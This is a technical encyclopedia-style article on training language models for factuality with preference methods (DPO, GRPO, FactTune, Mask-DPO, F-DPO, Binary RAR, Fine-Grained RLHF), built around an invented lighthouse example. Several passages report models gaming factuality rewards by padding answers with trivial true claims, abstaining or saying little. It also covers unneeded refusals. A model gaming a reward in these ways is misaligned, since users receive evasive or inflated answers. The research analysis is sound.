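# Multi-objective preference optimisation for factuality in language models

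## Kinds of factual error and how preference fine-tuning works

Multi-objective preference optimisation for factuality is a group of training methods meant to reduce several kinds of factual error in a language model at once. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. It picks up most of its facts in pretraining, when it learns to predict very large amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune it, usually on example answers first and afterwards on preferences, which are judgements that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Those judgements can come from people, a second model or a program that checks facts.

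Preference fine-tuning needs answers ranked from better to worse, but factual errors have no inherent order. An answer can state a falsehood, go beyond a document the user supplied, leave out half of what the user asked for, or decline to answer. Whoever builds the training signal has to decide, for example, whether a refusal is worse than a wrong date. Much of the research is about how to make such decisions, or how to avoid making them before training starts.

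### The kinds of error

An invented example shows the differences. Suppose reliable reference works all give the same three facts about the lighthouse at Skerrow Point: Thomas Hale designed it, it first shone in 1871, and its last keeper left in 1988. A user asks a model for all three and supplies a leaflet with two passages. Passage A reads "The lighthouse first shone in 1817", because the printer swapped two digits. Passage B reads "Thomas Hale designed the lighthouse. Its last keeper left in 1988."

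| Answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Hale designed it, it first shone in 1817, and the last keeper left in 1988. | World-knowledge error: 1817 contradicts established fact. The leaflet supports every claim. |
| Hale designed it, it first shone in 1871, and the last keeper left in 1988. | Context error: the leaflet contradicts 1871. Every claim is true. |
| Hale designed it, and the last keeper left in 1988. | Omission: the date of first light is missing. Both claims are true and the leaflet supports both. |
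| Hale designed it (passage A), it first shone in 1817 (passage A), and the last keeper left in 1988 (passage B). | Citation error: passage A does not mention Hale. The date is also a world-knowledge error. |
| I don't know. | Unneeded refusal: passage B answers two of the three parts. |
| Robert Crane designed it, it first shone in 1902, and the last keeper left in 1950. | World-knowledge error and context error in every claim. |

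A claim is a single checkable statement, so the first answer contains three. A world-knowledge error is a claim that contradicts established facts, whatever documents the model was given. A context error is a claim that the supplied document contradicts or does not support, even if the claim is true. An omission is information that the question calls for but the answer lacks. A citation error is a statement whose citation is missing, is irrelevant or does not support it.

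Abstention, meaning any refusal to answer, is an error only when the model could have answered correctly; it is then called an unneeded refusal. If the user had asked what the lighthouse cost, and neither the leaflet nor the model's training text gave the figure, "I don't know" would be the right reply, and a specific sum would be a guess even if it happened to be correct.

Every answer in the table has a fault because the leaflet contradicts the facts. A reply that gave both dates and pointed out the conflict would probably serve the user best, but a checker that compares each claim with the leaflet would still mark 1871 as unsupported.

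Researchers on automatic summarisation encountered true context errors early. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators mark unsupported spans in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four neural systems and by the journalists themselves. They called a span "intrinsic" if it garbled material from the article and "extrinsic" if it added material from outside it. One system's summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, a year that the article never mentioned. Such correct additions were rare, and over 90% of the extrinsic spans were wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a more even split. Of the 2,838 names, dates and other entities they labelled in 800 summaries by BART, a pretrained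 model, 15.5% were true but absent from the article, and 14.8% were absent and either false or impossible to verify. The two teams counted different units, and Maynez and colleagues had already seen pretrained systems make more of the true additions, so the figures need not conflict. On Cao and colleagues' data, though, a checker that treated every entity missing from the article as false would have been wrong about half the time.

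Newer models still override their input. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn structured data into text and preserve every value. When the data gave a counterfactual date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, Llama4-Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. Small and medium-sized models also added about twice as many unsupported details when the data were counterfactual as when they were accurate. Large models did not show this pattern.

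The opposite failure is a faithful answer that passes on a falsehood. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tests for this with 300 false statements from 21 domains, each presented both alone and inside a routine task whose instructions discourage unrequested comment. It looks for cases where a model corrects the statement when it appears alone but lets it stand in the task. Such a model can produce the right fact but still commits a world-knowledge error, because the task seems to require fidelity.

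Terminology in this literature is inconsistent. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and treat factuality as a separate matter. In one of their examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics after Paris has held the Games. The answer is false but agrees with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. They make this distinction because the remedies differ. Training a model to abstain when it is uncertain reduces fabrication but adds no knowledge, while retrieving fresh documents can supply the missing fact. The term "world-knowledge error" applies regardless of cause, so it covers the Tokyo answer.

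"Grounding" is a broader term that covers both standards. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a grounded claim as one supported by the supplied context or, where there is no context, by reliable world knowledge. By that definition, 1817 is the grounded date when the leaflet is supplied, but 1871 is the grounded date without it.

A model can answer correctly but cite passages that don't support its answer. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) score a statement's citation recall as 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together support it. They count a citation as irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the other citations support it without that one. In one comparison, ChatGPT either read five retrieved passages before answering or answered from memory, after which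 a program attached the best-matching passage. When ChatGPT answered from memory, its output contained nearly the same share of the expected short answers (38.3%, compared with 40.4%), but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Replies to short factual questions can be graded simply. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes a common scheme in which a judge model marks each reply correct, incorrect or, if the model abstained, not attempted. It also covers tests of whether a model refuses when the supplied context lacks the answer or contains conflicting answers.

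A long answer can mix true and false statements, so its factuality has to be measured in smaller units. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits model-written biographies into short statements, each containing one piece of information, and checks every statement against Wikipedia. Sentences were too large a unit because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The score is the share of statements that the chosen source supports, so it depends on that source. It also excludes abstentions. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and scored 58.3% on the biographies it wrote. Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its score by abstaining more or stating fewer facts.

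A later metric adds a reward for saying enough. In the notation of Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, an answer contains $T$ claims, of which the evidence supports $S$. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}.$$

$P$ is precision. $R_K$ is recall measured against a fixed target of $K$ supported claims. An answer that reaches the target has full recall, and further claims do not raise it. $F1@K$ is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R_K$, so it is low if either is low, and it is zero when $S$ is zero. Three hypothetical answers to the same prompt, with $K = 20$, score as follows.

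| Answer | $T$ | $S$ | $P$ | $R_{20}$ | $F1@20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Long | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Precision puts the short answer first and the long one last. $F1@20$ puts the medium answer first and the short one last.

The score depends heavily on $K$. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets $K$ to the median number of claims in models' answers in a given domain, whereas *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which is usually lower. Other work fixes $K$ at 100. With $K = 100$, the same long answer's recall drops to 0.18 and its score drops from 0.72 to 0.28.

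"Unsupported" is also a wider category than "false". Song and colleagues extract only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, then search the web for that evidence. When human annotators checked 320 such claims, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, the metric groups them with the inconclusive cases as "unsupported". *HAD* (2025), a system for detecting hallucinations, separates content that contradicts established knowledge from fabricated content that nobody can verify, such as an invented person. A training signal based on the merged label penalises both equally, along with true claims too obscure for the search to confirm.

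$R_K$ also differs from coverage, which is the share of the information a question calls for that the answer contains. An answer with twenty true claims about the lighthouse's paintwork would get full recall at $K = 20$ even if it never named the designer, and Amatya and colleagues found that such off-topic claims do count toward automatic claim scores. Measuring coverage properly requires a list of the information each question calls for.

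### From preferences to an updated model

A model generates answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Fine-tuning starts from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a model already trained on example answers. Developers freeze one copy of it and train another, $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$.

In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model gives each answer a number $r(x, y)$, and training maximises

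$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the model generates. The second is a penalty for differing from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move further apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could start to generate kinds of text on which the reward model is inaccurate, or generate only a few high-scoring answers.

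The reward model itself comes from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt with one marked better. The link between pairs and rewards is usually the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choice, under which the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

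Two responses with equal rewards each have a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its probability rises to about 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, to about 0.88. Fitting the reward model means choosing rewards that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The penalised objective has a known best solution, in which the ideal model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

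$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}.$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is identical for both answers, so it cancels. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. What remains is the loss that direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises:

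$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\right)\right].$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the set of pairs. Each $\rho$ is the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability under the reference model. At the start of training both ratios equal 1, so the bracket inside $\sigma$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket rises to 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly get the largest updates. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the reference probabilities implicitly enforce the drift penalty, which has no separate term in the formula.

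A fact-checking score can replace the human judge. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, sampled several answers to each prompt, split them into claims and had the model itself estimate the probability that each claim was true. They scored each answer by the average probability of its claims, then labelled the top-scoring fraction as preferred and the rest as rejected. Ten samples with the top three preferred would yield up to 21 pairs. The pairs don't record why one answer was preferred to the other. In the scoring example above, ranking by precision favours the short answer over the medium one, while ranking by $F1@20$ reverses the preference, and DPO can train on either label equally well.

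Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works on scores directly, with no need for pairs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of proximal policy optimisation, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network, often about as large as the language model, to predict the reward an answer should get. GRPO replaces that prediction with an average. For each prompt the current model generates a group of $G$ answers, a scorer gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer receives an advantage

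$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. A clipping rule removes any gain from moving a token's probability too far in one round, and the drift penalty is a separate term in the loss. The original mathematics experiments used 64 answers per question. Large groups are common because an advantage reflects only how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

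Suppose a group contains the three answers scored earlier and an abstention, which scores zero because it has no supported claims. With $F1@20$ as the reward, the group's mean is 0.48 and its standard deviation is 0.315. The medium answer gets an advantage of about +1.02, the long one +0.76, the short one −0.25 and the abstention −1.52. Training would therefore discourage the abstention most, even if the model had no reliable information about the subject and should have declined to answer. If all four answers had earned the same reward, every difference from the mean would be zero and the group would provide no training signal.

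### One number or several

Models can be compared on more than one objective using a Pareto front. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates, so moving from a point on the front to improve one objective makes another worse. Suppose four training runs produce models with average (precision, coverage) scores of (1.0, 0.25), (0.8, 0.8), (0.6, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.7). The fourth model is not on the front because the second is better on both objectives. The choice among the other three depends on how much coverage a user would give up for precision, which further measurement of the models cannot determine.

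Most methods make the choice before training, by scalarisation, which means turning several objectives into one number. The usual tool is a weighted sum, whose limits are a subject in themselves. When the number serves as the training signal it is a composite reward. Wang and colleagues, for instance, train one model with GRPO on

$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,R_{\text{rel}},$$

where $G$ is 1 if no sentence lacks support and 0 otherwise, $C$ is a coverage score between 0 and 1 from a checklist written for the question, and $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. A fully grounded answer that covers nothing on the checklist and loses the comparison earns 0.5. So does an answer with an unsupported sentence that covers everything and wins. GRPO gives the two the same advantage if they appear in the same group, although they fail in opposite ways.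 Multiplying scores is another way to build a composite: $G \times C$ would act as a gate, with a single unsupported sentence cancelling all credit for coverage. In DPO the merging can happen one step earlier, when a combined score decides which answer in a pair is the preferred one.

Training keeps the objectives separate only if each update uses a separate score for each objective. A method might improve coverage while keeping the rate of context errors below a fixed limit, or compute an update for each objective and look for a direction that harms none of them. Reporting several scores after training is not enough. Wang and colleagues measure grounding, coverage and the number of claims separately, but every update in their training runs used a single score.

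## Training on a single factuality score

The simplest way to optimise a model for factuality is to give each answer one factuality score and train the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Methods with separate objectives have to beat this baseline, which has improved considerably since researchers first tried it.

### From sampled answers to preference pairs

Human fact-checking costs too much to supply preference pairs in bulk: Min and colleagues paid about $2,000 for annotations of 505 biographies. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, automated the job with a procedure they named FactTune:

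1. A language model generates several answers to each prompt, ten for a biography and six for a medical question.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into claims.
3. A program estimates how likely each claim is to be true.
4. The average of those estimates becomes the answer's score.
5. Every answer is paired with every other answer to the same prompt. The higher score marks the preferred one, and ties drop out. Ten answers give up to 45 pairs.
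6. DPO trains the model on the pairs.

Step 3 has two versions. In the retrieval version, a small fact-checking model compares each claim with Wikipedia, so the answer's score is its precision. The other version needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, such as "In what year did the Skerrow Point lighthouse first shine?", and the model answers it 20 times. Suppose 14 answers give 1871 and six give 1817. The claim's score is then either the share of the most common answer, 0.7, or the sum of the squared shares, $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Neither number depends on which year the original answer gave. The score is therefore higher for subjects on which the model is consistent, and a misconception that the model repeats all 20 times gets the maximum score of 1.

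The table gives the average numbers of correct and incorrect claims per answer for Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. The last row uses the share of the most common answer.

| Model | Biographies: correct / incorrect | Medical answers: correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.47 / 6.49 | 10.68 / 6.22 |
| Llama-2-Chat (Meta's own preference training) | 21.41 / 6.30 | 9.61 / 6.69 |
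| FactTune, Wikipedia | 19.32 / 2.76 | 13.29 / 2.97 |
| FactTune, the model's own confidence | 11.74 / 3.51 | 12.94 / 5.26 |

The reported error reductions changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, released under the same title, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reported that FactTune cut the error rate of Llama-2-Chat by 58% for biographies and 40% for medical questions. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2024 gives 53% and 50%, based on larger test sets of 125 people (up from 59) and 100 medical conditions (up from 50). However, its results show the share of incorrect claims in biographies falling from 22.6% to 12.0%, which is a reduction of 47% rather than 53%. A reduction of about half is a fair summary for both tasks.

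That comparison also overstates the method's benefit a little, because the FactTune models in the table did not start from Llama-2-Chat. When Tian and colleagues applied the retrieval version to Llama-2-Chat, incorrect claims fell from 6.30 to 4.38 per biography but only from 6.69 to 6.21 per medical answer. These results are for small models from 2023 and matter now mainly because later methods use the same training recipe.

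The results for the older Llama-1 also show an early problem, in that the confidence version gained precision partly by leaving things out. It reached 81.9% correct claims in biographies and the retrieval version 81.2%, so their training scores were nearly the same. But the confidence version produced only 9.74 correct claims per biography, down from 13.54 before DPO, while the retrieval version produced 14.51.

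### Factuality alongside instruction following

Training a model on preferred answers that are more factual than its own can make it less factual. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on biographies with Llama-2 7B. Giving the model retrieved passages raised the precision of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. But when these biographies were the preferred answers in DPO and the model's unaided ones were the rejected answers, precision after training fell to 23.5%. It was 41.6% when both answers in each pair came from the unaided model and FActScore ranked them. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the retrieved material was new to the model, so training taught it to make claims about things it hadn't learned.

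FLAME also accounts for requests that don't need factual accuracy, such as a story about a pig on the moon. It first asks the model whether a prompt requires factual knowledge, as a request for a history of coffee would. For supervised fine-tuning, it uses the pretrained model's own answers to fact-seeking prompts and human-written answers to other prompts. For DPO, it creates pairs of answers to all prompts, ranked by instruction following on a scale of 1 to 5. Fact-seeking prompts also get a pair ranked by the share of correct claims, which FLAME discards if the two answers differ by more than half a point on instruction following.

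Lin and colleagues tested each set of pairs on Llama-2 70B, first alone and then together. The win rate in the table comes from AlpacaEval, which has a judge model compare two systems' answers to 805 general instructions. Here, the comparison is with the model trained only on the instruction-following pairs.

| Pairs used in DPO | Win rate | Biography precision | Correct / incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|
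| None | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| Instruction following | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| Factuality | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 |

Training only on instruction-following pairs made biographies longer and less accurate, while training only on factuality pairs made them more accurate but the model less helpful. With both sets, the model was as helpful as with instruction-following pairs alone, and its biography precision was the same as before DPO. Adding the modified supervised fine-tuning raised precision to 47.9%, with a win rate of 51.2%. The pretrained model, with a few example biographies in its prompt and no fine-tuning, still had higher precision (53.1%).

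FLAME is a small first step towards separate objectives. It uses two scores to rank its preference pairs, but trains on all the pairs with the same DPO loss, which doesn't distinguish between pairs ranked by different scores. Lin and colleagues also tried a composite reward for the factuality pairs, adding five times the factuality score to the instruction-following score. The win rate was 50.1% and biography precision 45.1%, so merging the two scores hardly hurt performance. FLAME separates factuality from helpfulness, but it still uses a single score, the share of claims that are correct, to cover every kind of factual error.

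### Cleaner labels

A preferred answer usually contains some false sentences. Because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, DPO raises the probability of these false sentences along with the true ones. It also lowers the probability of true sentences in the rejected answer. To address this, FactAlign (2024) adds a factuality label for each sentence to the judgement of the whole answer.

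Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, remove the misleading sentences from the loss. A checking model, ANAH-v2, marks each sentence as true or false. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of true sentences form a pair, as in ordinary factuality DPO. Training then uses only the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{\text{true } s \,\in\, y_w} \log \rho(s) \;-\; \beta \sum_{\text{false } s \,\in\, y_l} \log \rho(s)\right)\right],$$

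where $\rho(s)$ is the same ratio as in DPO, taken for one sentence given the text before it. If the preferred answer has four true sentences and one false, and the rejected answer one true and four false, ordinary DPO pushes two of the ten sentences the wrong way. Mask-DPO leaves those two alone.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 others from the same collection, about topics absent from the training set. The share of sentences that ANAH-v2 judged true rose from 49.2% to 77.5%. Ordinary DPO, using the same pairs without masking, raised it to 68.4%, which accounts for most of the gain. ANAH-v2 had also labelled the training data, so its scores may favour the trained model. On the same test questions, FActScore rose from 19.4% to 25.6%.

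Precision on biographies rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, although training included no biography prompts. This was slightly above FactTune on the same base model (38.0%). Incorrect claims per biography fell by about half, from 31.57 to 15.24, but correct claims also fell, from 16.83 to 12.16. Masking makes the sentence labels more exact, but it cannot penalise omissions because a missing sentence has no label.

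Training seems to carry over better to topics that the model itself represents as similar to the training topics. Gu and colleagues split the training topics into those near the test topics and those far from them, measuring distance with Llama's internal representations. Training on the near group gave a score of 73.4%, and training on the far group gave 68.9%. When they measured distance with a different model's representations, the gap was less than one point, about the same as between two random groups. Covering more topics also helped. With the same amount of data, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%.

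Preference datasets made for general helpfulness have a cruder fault. Sometimes the preferred answer is the false one, because the judge liked how confident it sounded. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, found that standard DPO on such data raised the hallucination rate of five of the seven models they tested. Their alternative, F-DPO, gives every answer a binary label $h$, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. If the preferred answer has label 1 and the rejected answer label 0, F-DPO swaps them. It then subtracts a margin from the quantity inside the DPO loss:

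$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l) - \lambda\,\Delta h\right)\right)\right], \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w.$$

After the swap, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual. If both answers have the same label, $\Delta h$ is 0 and the loss is ordinary DPO.

The margin keeps DPO updates strong on pairs with a clear factual difference. The strength of an update is proportional to one minus the value of $\sigma$. With $\lambda = 100$, as in the main experiments, and an illustrative $\beta = 0.1$, this factor starts at 0.5 for an ordinary pair and nearly 1 for a pair with the margin. Once training has raised the difference in log-ratios to 20, the factor has fallen to 0.12 for the ordinary pair but is still above 0.99 for the pair with the margin.

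The hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B was 0.424 before training, 0.302 after standard DPO and 0.084 after F-DPO. Swapping alone brought it to 0.280 and the margin alone to 0.150, so the margin had the larger effect. The rate for Gemma-2-2B, however, rose from 0.098 to 0.116. The rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10. GPT-4o-mini had also labelled the training data, so any consistent errors it makes would affect both. Chaduvula and colleagues found that its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample ($r = 0.8$). They also tested Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where multiple-choice accuracy, which is measured without a judge, rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. They acknowledge that a binary label cannot represent a partly correct answer or a missing caveat.

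### Rewarding only answers with no contradiction

The best argument for a single score comes from a method that uses an even coarser one, binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use GRPO with a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

Training prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, a web search using a reference answer as the query collects up to ten pages in advance. During training, a program picks the eight most relevant passages for each new answer, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against them in one pass. Skipping claim extraction makes training two to four times as fast as with a claim-by-claim reward. The model looks only for contradictions, so an answer isn't penalised for a true claim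 too obscure for the search to find, or for an invented claim that none of the pages address. "I don't know" scores 1 because it contradicts nothing.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. A version of VERISCORE computes the share of claims that the retrieved pages support, and the DPO pairs and one of the two GRPO rewards use this score. The long answers are biographies and descriptions of other subjects.

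| Training | Incorrect claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO, share of supported claims | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| GRPO, share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

For long answers, training on the binary reward made the model only slightly more accurate than training on the share of supported claims, but it avoided the drop in helpfulness. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the claims the model dropped were false, so this is about as good a result as a single score could give.

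The trained model gives fewer wrong short answers largely because it declines to answer more often. The reductions quoted in the paper's abstract, "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on the question sets PopQA and GPQA, are in percentage points. The proportional reductions are 62% and 43%. The trained model declined 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions, while the original model rarely declined any. When the prompt required a guess, the trained model was about as accurate as the original, so training had not removed its ability to answer correctly.

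Chen and colleagues argue that a binary reward resists reward hacking. If an answer has 16 true claims out of 20, adding 20 trivial true claims raises the share of supported claims from 0.80 to 0.90, but the binary reward stays at 0 until all four false claims are gone. They found that the model trained on the share of supported claims tended to add true but irrelevant statements and to answer in generalities.

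But a model can still exploit a binary reward by saying less. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, an answer with five claims is free of errors 77% of the time, and one with twenty claims 36% of the time. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, with a drift penalty of $\beta = 10^{-3}$, the model obtained the reward with short, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Tripling the penalty prevented this. They also stopped training whenever a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, so the resistance to hacking came from the reward and these safeguards together. A binary reward is not enough by itself, because helpfulness still suffered when they converted the share of supported claims to 0 or 1 with a cut-off at 0.5.

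Another team has since tried the method with less success. *Only Say What You Know*, which proposes a competing method, includes Binary RAR as a baseline and scores it by $F1@K$ averaged over five benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to 68.1, but Qwen3-8B only moved from 65.6 to 65.8, and Qwen3-4B fell from 60.6 to 59.7. The change of metric doesn't explain the small gain on Qwen3-8B. With $K = 20$, $F1@K$ calculated from Chen and colleagues' claim counts for biographies would rise from about 35 to 51, whereas the second team's biography score for Qwen3-8B went from 39.9 to 40.1. Differences in training data or settings could be responsible, and a team with a rival method has less reason to tune a baseline carefully. Still, the second team did not reproduce the strongest published result for a single score on the same model.

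### Different errors with the same score

Suppose a user asks for five facts about the Skerrow Point lighthouse, and the model can give all five correctly. The table shows how seven possible answers score on Binary RAR and on the share of claims that the retrieved pages support.

| Answer | What is wrong with it | Share supported | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. All five facts | Nothing | 1.0 | 1 |
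| B. The designer's name and nothing else | Omission of four facts | 1.0 | 1 |
| C. All five facts, but with a wrong date | World-knowledge error | 0.8 | 0 |
| D. All five facts, one of them missing from the retrieved pages | Nothing | 0.8 | 1 |
| E. Four true claims and one false one about the paintwork | World-knowledge error and omission of all five facts | 0.8 | 0 |
| F. "I don't know" | Unneeded refusal | No claims to score | 1 |
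| G. Five false claims | Five world-knowledge errors | 0.0 | 0 |

FactTune would discard any pair made from C, D and E as a tie, so its training data would not rank a wrong date against an answer to a different question. Under Binary RAR, a GRPO group of A, C, F and G would receive rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, which give advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. Training would therefore reinforce the refusal as much as the complete answer, and discourage one wrong date as much as five invented claims.

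When two answers earn the same reward, the ideal solution of the penalised objective multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. If the reference model was a hundred times more likely to give answer A than answer F, the ideal trained model is too. This is an argument for using a single score, and Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation of their own results, in which the drift penalty preserves correct answers that the reward alone would not distinguish from refusals.

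The defence depends on the reference model already behaving well. If that model tends to leave things out, training on a score that doesn't penalise omissions does nothing to correct this. Deliberately changing the balance requires extra measurements. A list of the facts the question calls for would separate A from B, and C from E. To tell F from a justified abstention, the trainer would need to know whether the model could have answered.

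## Turning each kind of error into a training signal

Developers can train on separate measurements of factual error in two ways. They can give each kind of error its own reward and add the rewards up as the model writes during reinforcement learning. Or they can build preference pairs whose rejected answers contain particular errors, then run ordinary DPO. Both methods weight the errors against each other, but the second doesn't require developers to specify the weights explicitly.

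### A reward model for each error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced the first method, Fine-Grained RLHF, in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They started from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers need several facts, and supplied Wikipedia passages with each question. They fine-tuned a small model, T5-large, on 1,000 human-written answers and had it answer the remaining questions. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in its answers to create the QA-Feedback dataset.

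| What the workers marked | Kind of factual error | Unit that gets a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | None | Sub-sentence (a stretch of text ending at a comma, semicolon or full stop) |
| Facts that the passages contradict or do not support | Context error | Sentence |
| Missing information | Omission | Whole answer |

The units are based on what the workers could agree on. Two workers rarely marked exactly the same span, but they agreed on whether a sub-sentence had a relevance problem 83% of the time, on whether a sentence had a factual error 92% of the time, and on whether an answer was complete 85% of the time. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, no longer than comparing four answers.

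Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each row of the table. The relevance and factuality models are classifiers that give a segment +1 if they find no error and −1 if they find one. The completeness model gives the whole answer a number. It learns from pairs of answers, in which the better one shares more passage material with a worker's corrected answer. During training with proximal policy optimisation, the reward at token $t$ is

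$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k R_k(t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $R_k(t)$ is model $k$'s score for the segment that ends at token $t$, or zero if no segment ends there. The last term is the drift penalty. The main experiments used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

Suppose a user asks who designed the Skerrow Point lighthouse, when it first shone and when its last keeper left. The model replies, "Thomas Hale designed the lighthouse, which has white walls. It first shone in 1902." The passages mention the white walls and give 1871 as the year it first shone. If the completeness model scores the answer at −0.4, the rewards before the drift penalty are as follows.

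| Point in the answer | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "lighthouse" | +0.3 | | | +0.30 |
| After "walls" | −0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.20 |
| After "1902" | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.12 | −0.32 |

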